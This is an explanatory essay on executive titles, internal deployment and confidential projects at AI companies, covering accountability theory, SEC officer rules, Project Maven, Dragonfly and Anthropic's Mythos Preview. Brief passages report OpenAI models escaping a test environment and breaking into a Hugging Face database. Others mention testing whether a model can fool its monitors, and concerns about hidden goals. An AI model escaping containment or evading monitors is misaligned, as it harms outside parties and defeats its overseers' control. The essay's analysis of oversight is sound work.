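# Unusual executive titles and confidential projects at AI companies

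## The people, the projects and the question of who answers for them

Some technology companies give senior managers titles, such as "chief of disruption" or "chief futurist", that do not describe the work they run. AI companies also do much of their most important work in private. These practices have separate causes, and an unusual title is not evidence of a confidential project. Both affect outsiders who want to know who is responsible for a piece of work, because outsiders usually have to start from what the company publishes, which is often a list of names and titles with a line or two about each team.

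### Who runs a technology company

A company's shareholders usually elect its board of directors. The board appoints the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and supervises management, but directors meet only occasionally and rely on managers for most of what they know. The chief executive runs the business day to day and delegates parts of it to other senior managers. An executive's remit is the area of work they are responsible for. Some of these managers are officers, who have legal duties because of their role or appointment, regardless of their title. The teams below them do most of the work.

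*Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report in The Standard, examined the papers that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed for its stock market listing. An independent trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect a majority of the board, so ordinary shareholders cannot choose most of the directors. Anthropic's seven co-founders have 50.1% of the votes on certain other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The board also has a safety and risk committee, which had two members at the time of the filing. Anthropic has since become a publicly traded company, and The Irish Times discussed its structure in *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026).

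OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, divides its safety decisions among several bodies. Under the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which explains how the company handles severe risks from its models, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

Formal organization charts leave out much of what executives do. OpenAI employees told The New York Times that the company's president and its chief information security officer made many of the day-to-day decisions about security, and that the chief executive was not closely involved (the report was carried by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, 2026). If their account is right, nobody outside the company could have guessed from the ordinary title "president"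 that the job included those decisions.

### From training to release

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. To train a model, the company runs a learning program over enormous quantities of data, on thousands of chips, until the model can write, reason and use software. Staff then train the model further to behave as they want, test it and decide whether to release it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the process into research, where staff train and test models in sealed-off computing environments; internal deployment, where employees use them for practical work; and external deployment, where people outside the company get access. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

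Internal deployment is putting an AI system to working use inside the company that built it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes it from development because the system is already performing tasks and producing value. Researchers disagree about what the term covers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) counts only systems that a company makes available exclusively to itself. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts any model that does work shaping the developer's own research or infrastructure, even if customers can use the same model. This last definition seems better for questions of responsibility, because a manager who lets a model rewrite the company's training code has made the same decision whether or not the public can rent that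 model. However, it leaves out routine uses such as drafting emails, which are still working uses.

A model can spend a long time in this stage. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, and that access may extend to the whole company, selected teams or only a few leaders. Staff may also work with versions that have fewer restrictions. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and internal systems that can write experimental code or launch training runs.

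Much of this work now goes into building the next model. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude had written over 80% of the company's internal code, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described Claude as "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude".

An unreleased model is a trained AI model that the public cannot use. A confidential project is work that a company has not disclosed to the public, whether or not its board, a regulator or an outside evaluator knows of it. Internal deployment, unreleased models and confidential projects do not always go together. Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem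 more than 150 years old, with the help of an unreleased version of Claude. The public could not use that model but knew about it. Meta kept a tool called TestGen-LLM for internal use on its Facebook and Instagram platforms, but an academic paper described it.

The balance between internal use and public release may be shifting. Mills, drawing on more than two dozen sources, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people at both companies are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. The public would then have no user complaints, outside research or product coverage to learn from, and would have to rely on what the companies chose to disclose.

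Harm, however, can reach people outside the company. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models, one of them unreleased, had escaped an isolated environment and broken into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This happened during testing rather than working use. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared it in Transformer to an aeroplane on a test flight crashing into people on the ground.

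### An invented case

In this invented case, a frontier developer has an executive with the title "chief of disruption", who runs a project that 40 employees know about. In the project, an unreleased model writes training code for its successor. On its website, the company says only that the team "explores new products".

This is internal deployment of an unreleased model within a confidential project. It is unclear from the facts given whether the board or a regulator knows, but the project would be confidential in the defined sense either way. The executive's title does not contribute to the confidentiality, since an outsider would know just as little about the model if the title were "vice president of research" and the web page were otherwise the same.

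### Secrecy, confidentiality and opacity

People use several words to describe a case like this one, often as if they were synonyms. Each word implies a different accusation, except for one that doesn't imply any.

In *Secrecy at Work*, a study of secrecy inside organisations, Costas and Grey follow the philosopher Sissela Bok in defining secrecy as deliberate withholding. Someone who forgets to mention a fact, or leaves out a detail irrelevant to the conversation, is not keeping a secret. Costas and Grey also do not treat secrecy as wrong in itself. A hospital, for example, should keep its patients' records secret but should not conceal malpractice.

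Confidentiality means withholding information under a rule about who may know it. It is closest to what Costas and Grey call formal secrecy, which rests on official rules or laws, as with Google's search algorithm. They contrast this with informal secrecy, such as the gossip about Steve Jobs's illness before Apple announced it. Confidentiality is therefore usually a kind of secrecy, but because someone adopted the rule for a reason, such as protecting a lead over rivals, an outsider who learns of the rule can ask whether the reason is good and who is allowed to know.

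Opacity means that outsiders cannot tell what is going on, whatever the cause. *How the machine thinks*, an article on machine-learning algorithms, distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate corporate or state secrecy, the observer's lack of technical knowledge, and the nature of machine learning itself. The last can affect insiders too, so some of the 40 staff in the invented case may be unable to explain why the model wrote a piece of code the way it did.

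The website's phrase "explores new products" could reflect secrecy, confidentiality or only opacity. It is secrecy if somebody chose the wording to keep rivals or critics from guessing the real work, and confidentiality if a company policy forbids staff to describe unreleased models. But the team may have built product prototypes two years ago and nobody has updated the page since, in which case the wording is opaque to outsiders but hides no secret. A reader cannot tell from the page which of these happened. Outsiders can often establish only opacity, so a charge of secrecy needs some evidence of what the company intended.

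### What accountability requires

Not knowing what a company is doing is a separate problem from having nobody who must answer for it. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, gives the standard account of the second problem. It defines accountability as a relationship between an actor (a person or an organisation) and a forum (such as a superior, a court, a parliament or a journalist). The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

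Bovens's definition requires the actor to be under an obligation, so a company that explains itself only when it chooses to does not qualify, although the obligation can be informal or even self-imposed. The account must also go to a particular forum. Bovens therefore holds that transparency is not enough, because a company can publish a great deal without anyone in particular examining it. Scholars have disputed whether consequences belong in the definition, since some would count reporting and debate as sufficient. Bovens includes them because the possibility of consequences, even if nobody imposes any, separates being held to account from merely supplying information. Bad publicity can count, as can fines or dismissals, and the forum may leave it to someone else to act, as an ombudsman does.

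Bovens wrote about public bodies in the European Union. A minister must account to parliament and, through it, to voters, while a company executive must account mainly to superiors and the board, and to regulators or courts where the law provides for it. The definition still applies to companies because it requires only an actor and a forum, but one has to apply it to each forum separately. The chief of disruption, for example, might be fully accountable to the chief executive without being accountable to the public.

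Bovens discusses the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to what an organisation does that outsiders struggle to work out who did what. A forum can hold responsible the organisation as a whole, the person at the top, every member, or each individual in proportion to their contribution. Bovens considers the individual approach the fairest way to judge people, but it requires the most knowledge of what happened inside the organisation.

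Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, want frontier developers to supply that knowledge by recording a named person with defined authority for every consequential decision, not just a committee or a title. They also warn, in a point close to Bovens's on consequences, that a record gives answerability but becomes accountability only if the explanation can lead to correction, institutional change or, where warranted, a sanction. Naming one person may invite scapegoating, so they say the record should also preserve the evidence, the objections and the institution's part in the decision.

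### What an outsider would need to learn

An outsider would need answers to several questions to hold anyone responsible for the invented project. The questions about the model and its use largely follow the disclosures that Charnock and colleagues propose, and those about the decision draw on work by Bovens and by Rosenbacke and colleagues.

1. Does the project exist? Nobody can ask about work they have never heard of, and Kwon and Casper conclude that governments and the public cannot reliably determine which systems companies deploy internally.

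2. What can the model do, and how is it related to the models that the public can use? A lightly adjusted version of a current product calls for less concern than a large jump in ability.

3. What work does it do, and how much of that work does a person check? Useful figures would be how long the model runs without human steering and what proportion of changes to the training code an expert reviews. For a model that helps to build its successor, the second figure may be the most revealing one on this list.

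4. What safeguards are in place, and has anyone tried to defeat them? Staff can test, for instance, whether the model is able to fool the systems that monitor it.

5. Who may use the model, and for what? Forty people know about the project, but that does not mean that all forty can run the model or change its instructions.

6. Who approved the work, when, and who could have stopped it? The chief of disruption is the natural person to ask first. It may turn out that this executive manages the team while the head of research decides what the model is allowed to touch. An outsider would also want to know whether anyone objected beforehand and whether anybody has ever used or tested the power to stop.

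7. To whom must that person explain the decision, and what can they do if the explanation is poor? If the answer is only the chief executive, who also wants the successor finished quickly, there is a forum, but not one that is likely to ask hard questions.

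## What an unusual executive title tells an outsider

No major AI company appears to have a "chief of disruption". The nearest title in real use is "chief disruption officer", which appears mostly in writing about management and is used to mean different things. CIO Africa's *3 ways to take charge of disruption* notes that CDO can stand for chief digital officer, chief data officer or chief disruption officer, and gives the disruption officer the job of upsetting a company's own processes and business models. *Position highlight chief digital and disruption officer*, by the recruitment firm Stanton Chase, describes someone who has managed large-scale change and borrows ideas from other industries. An article on GE's website suggested the title while discussing Uber's effect on taxi firms.

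Supporters of the post argue that companies otherwise create a new chief for every trend, and that one permanent executive should rethink the whole business instead. They also concede that heads of strategy often do this work already, without the title. A company could presumably also give someone the title without much of the work. None of these descriptions connects the post with secret research.

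### What real titles convey

Some unusual executive titles are jokes. In March 2021 the carmaker Tesla told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, that its chief executive, Elon Musk, had become "Technoking of Tesla" and its finance chief, Zach Kirkhorn, "Master of Coin". Both men kept their existing titles, according to Wahba (2021) in *Tesla tells SEC that Musk is now its ‘Technoking’ too*. Electrek's *Elon Musk officially gives himself joke title of ‘Technoking’ at Tesla* (2021) treated the announcement as a joke, and TechCentral (2021) reported that Tesla did not explain it. Tesla announced at the same time that Jerome Guillen, its president of automotive, had become president of Tesla Heavy Trucking. Guillen's conventional title was more useful to an investor because it showed that his job had changed.

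Other titles, such as "chief AI officer" today, show what a company wants people to think it cares about. Lazzaro (2025), in *Maturing AI, business impact, and agents galore*, describes the core of the job, across many industries, as overseeing how a company develops and uses AI. That remit is real but broad, and an outsider cannot tell from the title whether the holder controls the engineers and the money or advises the managers who do.

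A good announcement can supply much of what a title leaves out. When Disney appointed its first chief technology officer in September 2026, it said the person would report to the chief executive and be responsible for data and AI platforms, enterprise technology and infrastructure, and modernising how the whole company develops technology, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney names first-ever chief technology officer* (2026). Even a title this familiar would not have supplied those details on its own. At Anthropic, the chief technology officer oversees the engineering organisation, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic's Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025), while a different executive, Tom Brown, looks after the computing infrastructure that trains the models.

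Most people outside the industry have never heard of Brown's title, "chief compute officer", but it is quite precise, since "compute" is the industry's word for the chips and data centres that AI work needs. The title of Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, is harder to interpret. He moved from head of policy to "head of public benefit" in March 2026, according to Mint's *IPO*, an article on the founders' shareholdings. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose legal purposes include public benefit as well as profit, so the phrase could in principle cover nearly everything the company does.

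"Special projects" is vaguer still, and probably the phrase most likely to make an outsider suspicious. In April 2026 Brad Lightcap stepped down as OpenAI's chief operating officer to lead special projects. Financial Express' *Who is Brad Lightcap?*, citing an internal memo that OpenAI confirmed, reported that this meant complex deals and investments. Lightcap would report directly to the chief executive, Sam Altman, and Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, would take over some of the commercial duties. Individual deals may well have been private, as negotiations usually are, but the general nature of the work was public within days. Lightcap announced his departure in August, and Business Today's *OpenAI longtime executive Brad Lightcap announces exit, teases next move* reported that he had spent the previous few months thinking about the future and about challenges that could affect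 the company's mission. That could describe a busy dealmaker or someone preparing to leave, and an outsider could not have known which from the title.

Some titles name a risk. OpenAI has had a "head of preparedness", a title that could be mistaken for a civil defence job. An outsider can work out what it means from the company's *Preparedness Framework*, and a job advertisement may add detail. The framework also shows that, on paper, the company's leadership makes the final decision on safeguards, which an outsider couldn't tell from the title. Whoever heads preparedness may still have a great deal of influence over what is recommended.

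### OpenAI's chief futurist

The best-documented case of an unusual title at an AI company began in September 2024, when Altman announced that Joshua Achiam would lead a new "mission alignment" team, which later closed. The team's purpose was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI able to do most of what people can do) benefits all of humanity. Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer, said the same day that she was leaving.

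In early 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported that the team's seven employees had moved to other teams and that Achiam would become the company's "chief futurist". OpenAI described the change as a routine reorganisation in a fast-moving company and said that the staff would do similar work on their new teams. Achiam described the new job as studying how the world will change in response to AI.

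The old name was also easy to misread. The team's subject was the company's mission, but in AI research "alignment" usually means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. A reader who saw that OpenAI had closed an alignment team might have wrongly concluded that it was giving up on that problem. The closure may still have mattered for other reasons.

The reported facts don't make clear whether becoming "chief futurist" was a promotion for Achiam, though the title sounds like one. The team Achiam had led no longer existed, and no report mentioned a new one. But a researcher may prefer studying the future to managing people, and someone with no staff can still influence the chief executive. The change could have been a sideways move, a demotion with a grand title, a job Achiam wanted, or more than one of these.

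It would be more useful to know what happened to the team's work. If the team used to ask whether a planned product fit the mission, does anyone ask now, and is anyone required to answer? OpenAI's explanation implies that the work continued in several places. That is possible, and spreading it out can make it more effective because the people doing it are closer to the decisions. It also makes the work harder to check from outside, because an outsider can no longer ask the leader of one seven-person team how it is going. None of this points to a confidential project, and there is no reason to think the new title was connected to one.

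### Posts that exist on paper

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan offered a general explanation of why a company might create a post that changes little. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), they argued that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because the people around them expect them to. A university has a planning office and a hospital has a safety committee partly because investors, regulators and the public regard an organisation without one as badly run. Having these structures gives an organisation legitimacy, which brings it money and support.

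The structure an organisation is expected to have may not suit its work. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations then practise decoupling, in which a formal structure or policy exists on paper while the work is done differently. They keep the structure, avoid inspecting the work too closely, state goals vaguely and trust staff to do their jobs. Decoupling does not require anyone to lie. A board may sincerely appoint a chief AI officer, and the engineers may still take instructions from the same people as before because nobody told them to stop.

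The theory predicts that a company will create an executive post most quickly when outsiders are paying attention to the subject it covers, but will be slow to transfer power from existing managers to the new executive. A new post can still make a difference under this theory, and researchers have tried to measure how often that happens.

The evidence is mixed, and much of it concerns financial performance rather than conduct. Nath and Mahajan's *Chief Marketing Officers* (2008) followed 167 companies from 2000 to 2004 and found that having a chief marketing officer in top management had no detectable effect on financial performance. Germann, Ebbes and Grewal's *The Chief Marketing Officer Matters!* (2015) studied up to 155 companies from 2000 to 2011, using statistical methods meant to account for companies choosing whether to have such an officer. It found that companies with one had a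 Tobin's q (the market value of a company relative to the cost of replacing its assets) about 15% higher than companies without one.

A closer parallel is the chief sustainability officer, a post that exists largely to change how a company behaves. In *Chief Sustainability Officers and Corporate Social (Ir)responsibility* (2020), Fu, Tang and Chen found that large US companies with such an officer did more that counted as socially responsible and less that counted as irresponsible. The link with reduced irresponsibility was stronger. However, companies that already mean to behave better are also more likely to appoint such an officer, and no statistical method can fully rule out that explanation. Sustainability in ordinary companies is also very different from the control of unreleased models at a handful of AI developers. The studies therefore give a reason not to assume that a new executive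 post has no real effect, but they cannot show whether any particular post has one.

### The legal test for an executive officer

US securities law has had to deal with the same difficulty, because companies have to disclose who their executive officers are, and a company could escape if the answer depended on job titles. Officers also carry legal duties, such as reporting serious problems upwards. The SEC's definition is Rule 3b-7, which appears in the federal code as the SEC's *§ 240.3b–7* (2012). It covers these people:

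- the president
- vice presidents who run a major part of the business, which can be a unit, a division or a department such as sales
- other officers whose job includes a "policy making function"
- anyone else who does comparable policy work for the company

The last item matters most in unusual cases because it can cover someone with any title or none. But the rule does not define "policy-making function". A note to a related rule on officers' share dealings excludes policy-making that is not significant. The law firm Williams Mullen complained in its commentary *Who are your Section 16 officers?* (2013) that the SEC had issued surprisingly little guidance beyond that.

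The fullest example, *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Gary A. Prince*, a 2013 judgment of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, concerns a man with an ordinary title. Prince, a former finance chief, had pleaded guilty to two felonies connected with that work, and an SEC order barred him from practising before the agency as an accountant. In 1998 Integral Systems, a maker of satellite ground systems, wanted to employ him full time. Its chief executive, Steven Chamberlain, tried to design a job that would not oblige the company to disclose Prince's record. Companies must disclose their officers, so Prince could not be one, and he became "Director of Mergers and Acquisitions" instead.

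Chamberlain did not let Prince sign contracts or cheques, hire or fire without permission, or present himself as a vice president. But Prince ran the acquisitions programme and oversaw the businesses that Integral bought. He was also an equal member of the small group that discussed company policy, and one former colleague testified that he was its most influential member after Chamberlain. He worked in the office next to Chamberlain's and was consistently among the five best-paid people in the company.

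The SEC argued that this made him an officer in fact. The court agreed with the SEC about the method. It followed several appeals courts in looking past the title to the person's actual duties, because otherwise a company could hide an important manager behind a word like "consultant". It then found against the SEC on the facts. Witness after witness said that Prince advised and Chamberlain decided, and the court held that influence over policy, even a lot of it, was not authority to make it. His pay and his office showed only that the company valued him. (The court did find that some of his work had broken the order against practising as an accountant.)

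The judge pointed out in a footnote that the ruling left a question open. Under the rule, vice presidents in charge of a principal function are executive officers whether or not they have final authority. Prince arguably had that kind of job, but the SEC had not made the argument, so the court did not decide the question. Williams Mullen also warned against reading too much into the result, since a company's top leaders nearly always make the final decisions about acquisitions.

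The invented chief of disruption has 40 colleagues and a model that writes its successor's training code. The title doesn't affect whether the executive is an executive officer. If the executive decides, without needing anyone's agreement, what work AI models may do on the company's training code, that looks like significant policy-making, and the executive would probably be an executive officer even with a small staff. If the executive instead proposes such rules and the chief executive approves them, the executive is probably not an executive officer on the reasoning in Prince's case. That could change if a court took up the argument from the footnote and treated the project as a principal function of the company, which would be plausible for a company whose business is training models.

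A company has to name fewer executive officers when its chief executive keeps more of the final decisions, though the same people may be running its most important work. Its list of executive officers is therefore good evidence that the people on it have authority, but weak evidence about anyone who is missing. If the chief of disruption were an executive officer, the company would have to identify that person, but this status would not by itself oblige it to describe what the model was doing.

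The rule also applies only to companies that have registered securities with the SEC, so until recently it excluded the main independent AI developers. Anthropic published its registration statement in October 2026. OpenAI had filed confidentially in June, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic's IPO Reality Check*. A confidential filing lets the SEC review a company's papers before the public can see them.

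Readers of such papers should check which list they are reading. Cooley's *Are You an Officer?* (2025), a law firm's summary table, separates executive officers from "named executive officers", a narrower group whose pay the company must publish. This group consists of the head of the company and some of its best-paid executive officers. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options* reported 2025 pay for three people at Anthropic: $17.96 million for the chief executive, $16.41 million for the president and $720,250 for the chief financial officer. The chief financial officer received no share awards that year, which accounts for most of the difference. Pay would be a poor way to rank their authority, as it was in Prince's case.

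### Ordinary titles can hide as much

There is little point in studying odd titles, because "vice president, research" can hide as much as "chief of disruption". Integral chose "Director of Mergers and Acquisitions" because it would attract no attention and trigger no disclosure, and an outsider looking for strange titles would have passed over it.

Christopher Olah's title at Anthropic is "member of the technical staff", which AI companies also give to engineers and researchers with no managerial role. Olah is a co-founder who works on understanding the internal workings of neural networks. The company's share filing showed him with about 242.9 million shares, the second-largest disclosed stake among the founders and slightly more than the chief executive's. A single special share also gives seven co-founders, including Olah, a joint majority of the votes, according to International Business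 Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Anthropic wasn't hiding this, since it published the information itself, but a reader going by titles alone would have put Olah somewhere in the middle of the staff list.

A conventional title lets an outsider make a default guess about the job. Most people would assume that a chief financial officer handles the accounts, and they would usually be right. They have no such guess for a chief futurist, but that can be an advantage, because they know that something is missing and may ask. The default guess about a "president" would not include day-to-day decisions on security, which OpenAI employees say their company's president was making, and few people would have thought to check.

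An unusual title is a weak reason to ask what somebody does, and no reason to suspect a secret. A change of title is a better reason to ask, because the company often has to explain, at least to its own staff, who will take over the old duties, and details come out then. The public learned what Dresser would be doing because Lightcap was giving up those duties. Similarly, when Sam McCandlish went from chief technology officer to "chief architect" at Anthropic in 2025, the useful news was that Rahul Patil had arrived to take charge of all the engineers. It is still unclear how much authority an architect has.

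### Facts that show authority

Reporting lines are the easiest evidence to find. Observer said in November 2025 that both Patil and McCandlish reported to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, which at least shows whom to ask about them. Palazzolo's *Anthropic*, an organisation chart for The Information, listed 64 "people with power" in May 2026 at the company, which had around 3,000 employees. The list included directors and members of its independent oversight body. A chart like this is probably a better guide to who has power than the titles on it, although it may omit a project leader two levels down. A direct line to the top can also mislead, as Lightcap reported to Altman in the new job while handing over duties from the old one.

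An executive's staff count shows whether they can get work done without borrowing other teams. For most of his time at Integral, Prince had no group reporting to him, and the court took this into account. Staff count is a rougher measure in AI than elsewhere, because a few people with a powerful model and enough chips can do work that once needed a large department, so the 40 people in the invented project might be a minor experiment or the most important team in the company.

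That makes the budget more telling, and at an AI company the most important budget is often computing time. An executive who can commit thousands of chips to a training run has real power, whatever their title. Companies seldom publish how they divide chips among teams, so outsiders can rarely use this test. An executive who runs the infrastructure also does not necessarily decide who uses it. Brown oversees the computers that train Anthropic's models, but this does not mean he chooses which models to train.

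Approval rights come closest to what an outsider wants to know, but they are the hardest to establish, sometimes even for insiders. Integral never wrote down the limits on Prince's job, though staff understood them well. In July 2005 its finance chief emailed employees that only officers, "including Prince", could sign contracts. She later testified that she had not meant to call him an officer, and she told him privately that he could not sign, but nobody sent the staff a correction. A month later Chamberlain ordered that no contract should go ahead until either he or Prince had approved it. On paper that made Prince a gatekeeper for the company's major business, but according to the employees who testified, he was only checking for serious mistakes.

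To understand the chief of disruption's authority, an outsider would need to know whether the executive can let the model change the training code without a second signature, whether approval involves judging the risks or just checking that the paperwork is complete, and whether anyone has ever been refused. A document with the executive's name in the approval box would not be enough to establish this.

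## Four kinds of confidential AI project

Knowing who approved a project does not tell an outsider what the company has kept back about it. People say "secret AI project" about at least four different situations:

- an unannounced product or company, which the public does not know exists
- an unreleased model that staff already use
- a hidden customer or purpose, where the technology may be familiar but the public does not know who wants it or why
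- an undisclosed method or result, where the company has announced a model but has not explained how it made it, or has left out something it learned

A project can fit more than one of these descriptions. Separating them still helps, because each kind of secrecy affects different people, who would need different information to protect themselves.

### An unannounced company

Prometheus, originally called Project Prometheus, is developing AI tools for engineers who design physical products. Amazon founder Jeff Bezos invested in it in late 2024, but the public learned about it only in November 2025. The New York Times broke the story, citing three people familiar with the company (Fortune, 2025). Bezos was to run it jointly with Vik Bajaj, a former Google executive.

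WIRED's *Jeff Bezos’ New AI Venture Quietly Acquired an Agentic Computing Startup* soon used corporate filings in Delaware to reveal a previously unreported acquisition. The morning after a dinner in San Francisco, Bajaj had formed an entity to buy General Agents, a small AI company. The entity and General Agents merged four days later.

By then many people knew about Prometheus, including more than 100 employees and the investors who had reportedly put in $6.2 billion (SiliconANGLE, *Jeff Bezos’ Project Prometheus reportedly acquires AI startup General Agents*, 2025). In April 2026 the Croatian site tportal, citing the Financial Times, reported that the company was also talking to sovereign wealth funds from Singapore and the Gulf. The founders did not discuss the company publicly until June, according to Axios' *Prometheus, Jeff Bezos' AI startup, is now worth $41 billion* (2026). Even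 then, Hoffman (2026) reported in *Jeff Bezos raises $12B for AI that builds things*, they would not name the manufacturers that had supplied them with test results or discuss their plan to buy industrial companies. In November 宇航猿 (2026), in *估值410亿美元，贝佐斯打造“物理世界的OpenAI”* on the Chinese site iFeng, put the staff at about 250 and found little on the company's website except a logo.

Start-ups often keep their work confidential, and this usually does little harm, since few outsiders depend on a product not yet on sale. Employees of the industrial companies that Prometheus might buy probably have the most reason to object to its secrecy. Savers whose money goes into the company through large funds might also want more detail. Hoffman notes that because so little information is public, Bezos is open to the criticism that investors are paying for a famous name.

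### An unreleased model in use

An unreleased model may be doing work, and making mistakes, before the public has heard of it. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026. The company had first reviewed the model's behaviour for 24 hours because it worried that the model might damage the company's systems. It had never done such a review before using a model internally. Anthropic disclosed this on April 7 in its *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and tests. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the same day, reports that staff used the model heavily for coding and generating data.

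On March 26, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that a draft announcement of the model had accidentally been left in a publicly searchable data store, along with close to 3,000 other unpublished files. The software behind Anthropic's blog made uploaded files public by default. Many of the files were old banners and logos, but the title of one mentioned an employee's parental leave. When Fortune told Anthropic about the leak, the company closed the store, blamed human error and confirmed that it was testing the model with a small group of customers.

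Anthropic (2026) formally announced the model on April 7 as part of Project Glasswing, a programme through which companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft use it to find and fix weaknesses in important software. Staff had therefore been using Mythos Preview for 30 days when the public first heard of it, and for six weeks when Anthropic announced it. Some outsiders knew earlier. Anthropic gave the model to external testers, including government organisations, and told Platformer that it had briefed senior US officials before launching Glasswing (*Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*).

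Most people who ran the software at risk did not know about Mythos Preview. It could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, so it mattered directly to organizations such as hospitals and water companies. An earlier warning might not have helped them much, because they could not have repaired flaws that nobody had described to them, and it might have encouraged attackers to look. The secrecy more clearly hindered anyone trying to judge Anthropic's internal precautions. The company's latest general risk report, from February, discussed no model more capable than Claude Opus 4.6. Someone reading it in March would not have learned that staff were using a considerably stronger model, and could not have asked whether 24 hours was long enough to check it.

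### A hidden customer or purpose

The US Department of Defense set up Project Maven in April 2017 to apply machine learning to drone footage, so that software could pick out vehicles and other objects for analysts. Google joined that September through a contract held by another company, and supplied tools based on TensorFlow, its freely available machine-learning software. The project and much of the technology were public, but Google did not announce its involvement, and the public did not know it was working for the military.

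Most of Google's employees did not know either. Some found out in early 2018 from a post on an internal mailing list, and Gizmodo reported the story that March. Google replied that the software flagged images for people to review and was for non-offensive uses only. Several thousand employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work, and about a dozen resigned. They disputed the project's purpose and size. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, had told staff the contract was worth $9 million, but The Intercept published internal emails in which the sales team expected revenue to grow to $250 million a year.

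In June 2018 Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ran out the following year. Google then published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons, a commitment it dropped in February 2025. Maven continued with other contractors, so the disclosure changed who did the work and, for some years, Google's policy, but the military still got the technology.

Dragonfly, a version of Google's search engine for China, was more secret. It was a search product rather than an AI project in today's sense, but it is one of the best-documented cases of a technology company hiding a project's purpose from its own staff. Work began in 2017. The Intercept used leaked documents to reveal it in August 2018, and reported that the service would block websites and searches about subjects such as human rights and peaceful protest. Only a few hundred of Google's roughly 88,000 employees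 knew about Dragonfly. According to The Intercept, managers warned people working on it that they could lose their jobs for discussing it with colleagues outside the project.

About 1,400 Google employees signed a letter complaining that they lacked the information to decide whether their work was ethical. An engineer might improve search software without knowing that another team planned to use it for censorship. The Intercept later reported that managers had shut Google's privacy and security specialists out of important meetings about Dragonfly. Google said it never cut privacy reviews short. Privacy reviews mattered because a prototype reportedly linked searches to users' phone numbers, which could have exposed people in China to punishment for what they looked up. In December 2018 Pichai told Congress that Google had no plans to launch a search service in China, and in July 2019 another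 executive told a Senate committee that the company had ended the project.

Secrecy about a customer or a purpose can do harm even if everybody understands the technology. The people a project may affect cannot object, and the company's specialists may not get to point out problems early, when they are easier to fix.

### An undisclosed method or result

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report included many test scores but omitted the model's size, its training data and method, and the computing power used to train it. OpenAI had published most of those details for GPT-3 three years earlier. Millions of people could soon use GPT-4, but researchers outside OpenAI did not know enough about how it worked to reproduce it or explain its failures.

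The gaps in Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview are smaller but bear more directly on safety. Anthropic says it removed some text that could help people misuse AI, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough benefit to the public. Two of the removals, both marked as protecting intellectual property, are in its argument that the model probably has no dangerous hidden goals. Anthropic argues that earlier models showed no sign of such goals and that it developed this one in a broadly similar way. It also argues that small changes to its usual training did not readily produce seriously misaligned models in experiments.

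The missing passages may describe details of training, but the public cannot be sure, so readers have to take some of the argument on trust. Anthropic gave the full text to its technical employees and an internal group called the Stress-Testing Team, and said that some outside reviewers would see it and be asked whether the removals were appropriate. This is much wider access than Google allowed for Dragonfly. Unlike a report that simply omits an awkward result, the public version also shows where text was removed, so outsiders at least know where to direct their questions.

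Secrecy can also keep useful methods from other developers. If a company finds a better way to detect a misbehaving model and treats it as proprietary, its rivals will go on using worse methods.

### How companies keep work confidential

A code name lets staff book rooms, label files and talk in a corridor without revealing what they are working on. It also makes projects hard for outsiders to count. The leaked Anthropic drafts used both "Mythos" and "Capybara", which might have looked like two models. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reported that the drafts were two versions of one blog post, identical except for the name, apparently because Anthropic was choosing between the two.

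Need-to-know access means that people can open only the files and systems their work requires. Stix and colleagues recommend a form of it for powerful internal models, with levels of access based on necessity and possibly security clearance. The rule limits the damage that one careless or dishonest person can do, but it also means that fewer people might notice if something is wrong. It also covers only the systems that someone thought to include. For example, Anthropic may have guarded the Mythos model very carefully, but the announcement was in the blog software.

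Companies have to tell some outsiders, such as investors, suppliers and early customers, about confidential projects. They normally ask these people to sign a non-disclosure agreement, a contract in which the recipient promises not to pass the information on or use it for other purposes. Employees make similar promises when they join, and some companies have used much broader agreements to stop staff from criticising them.

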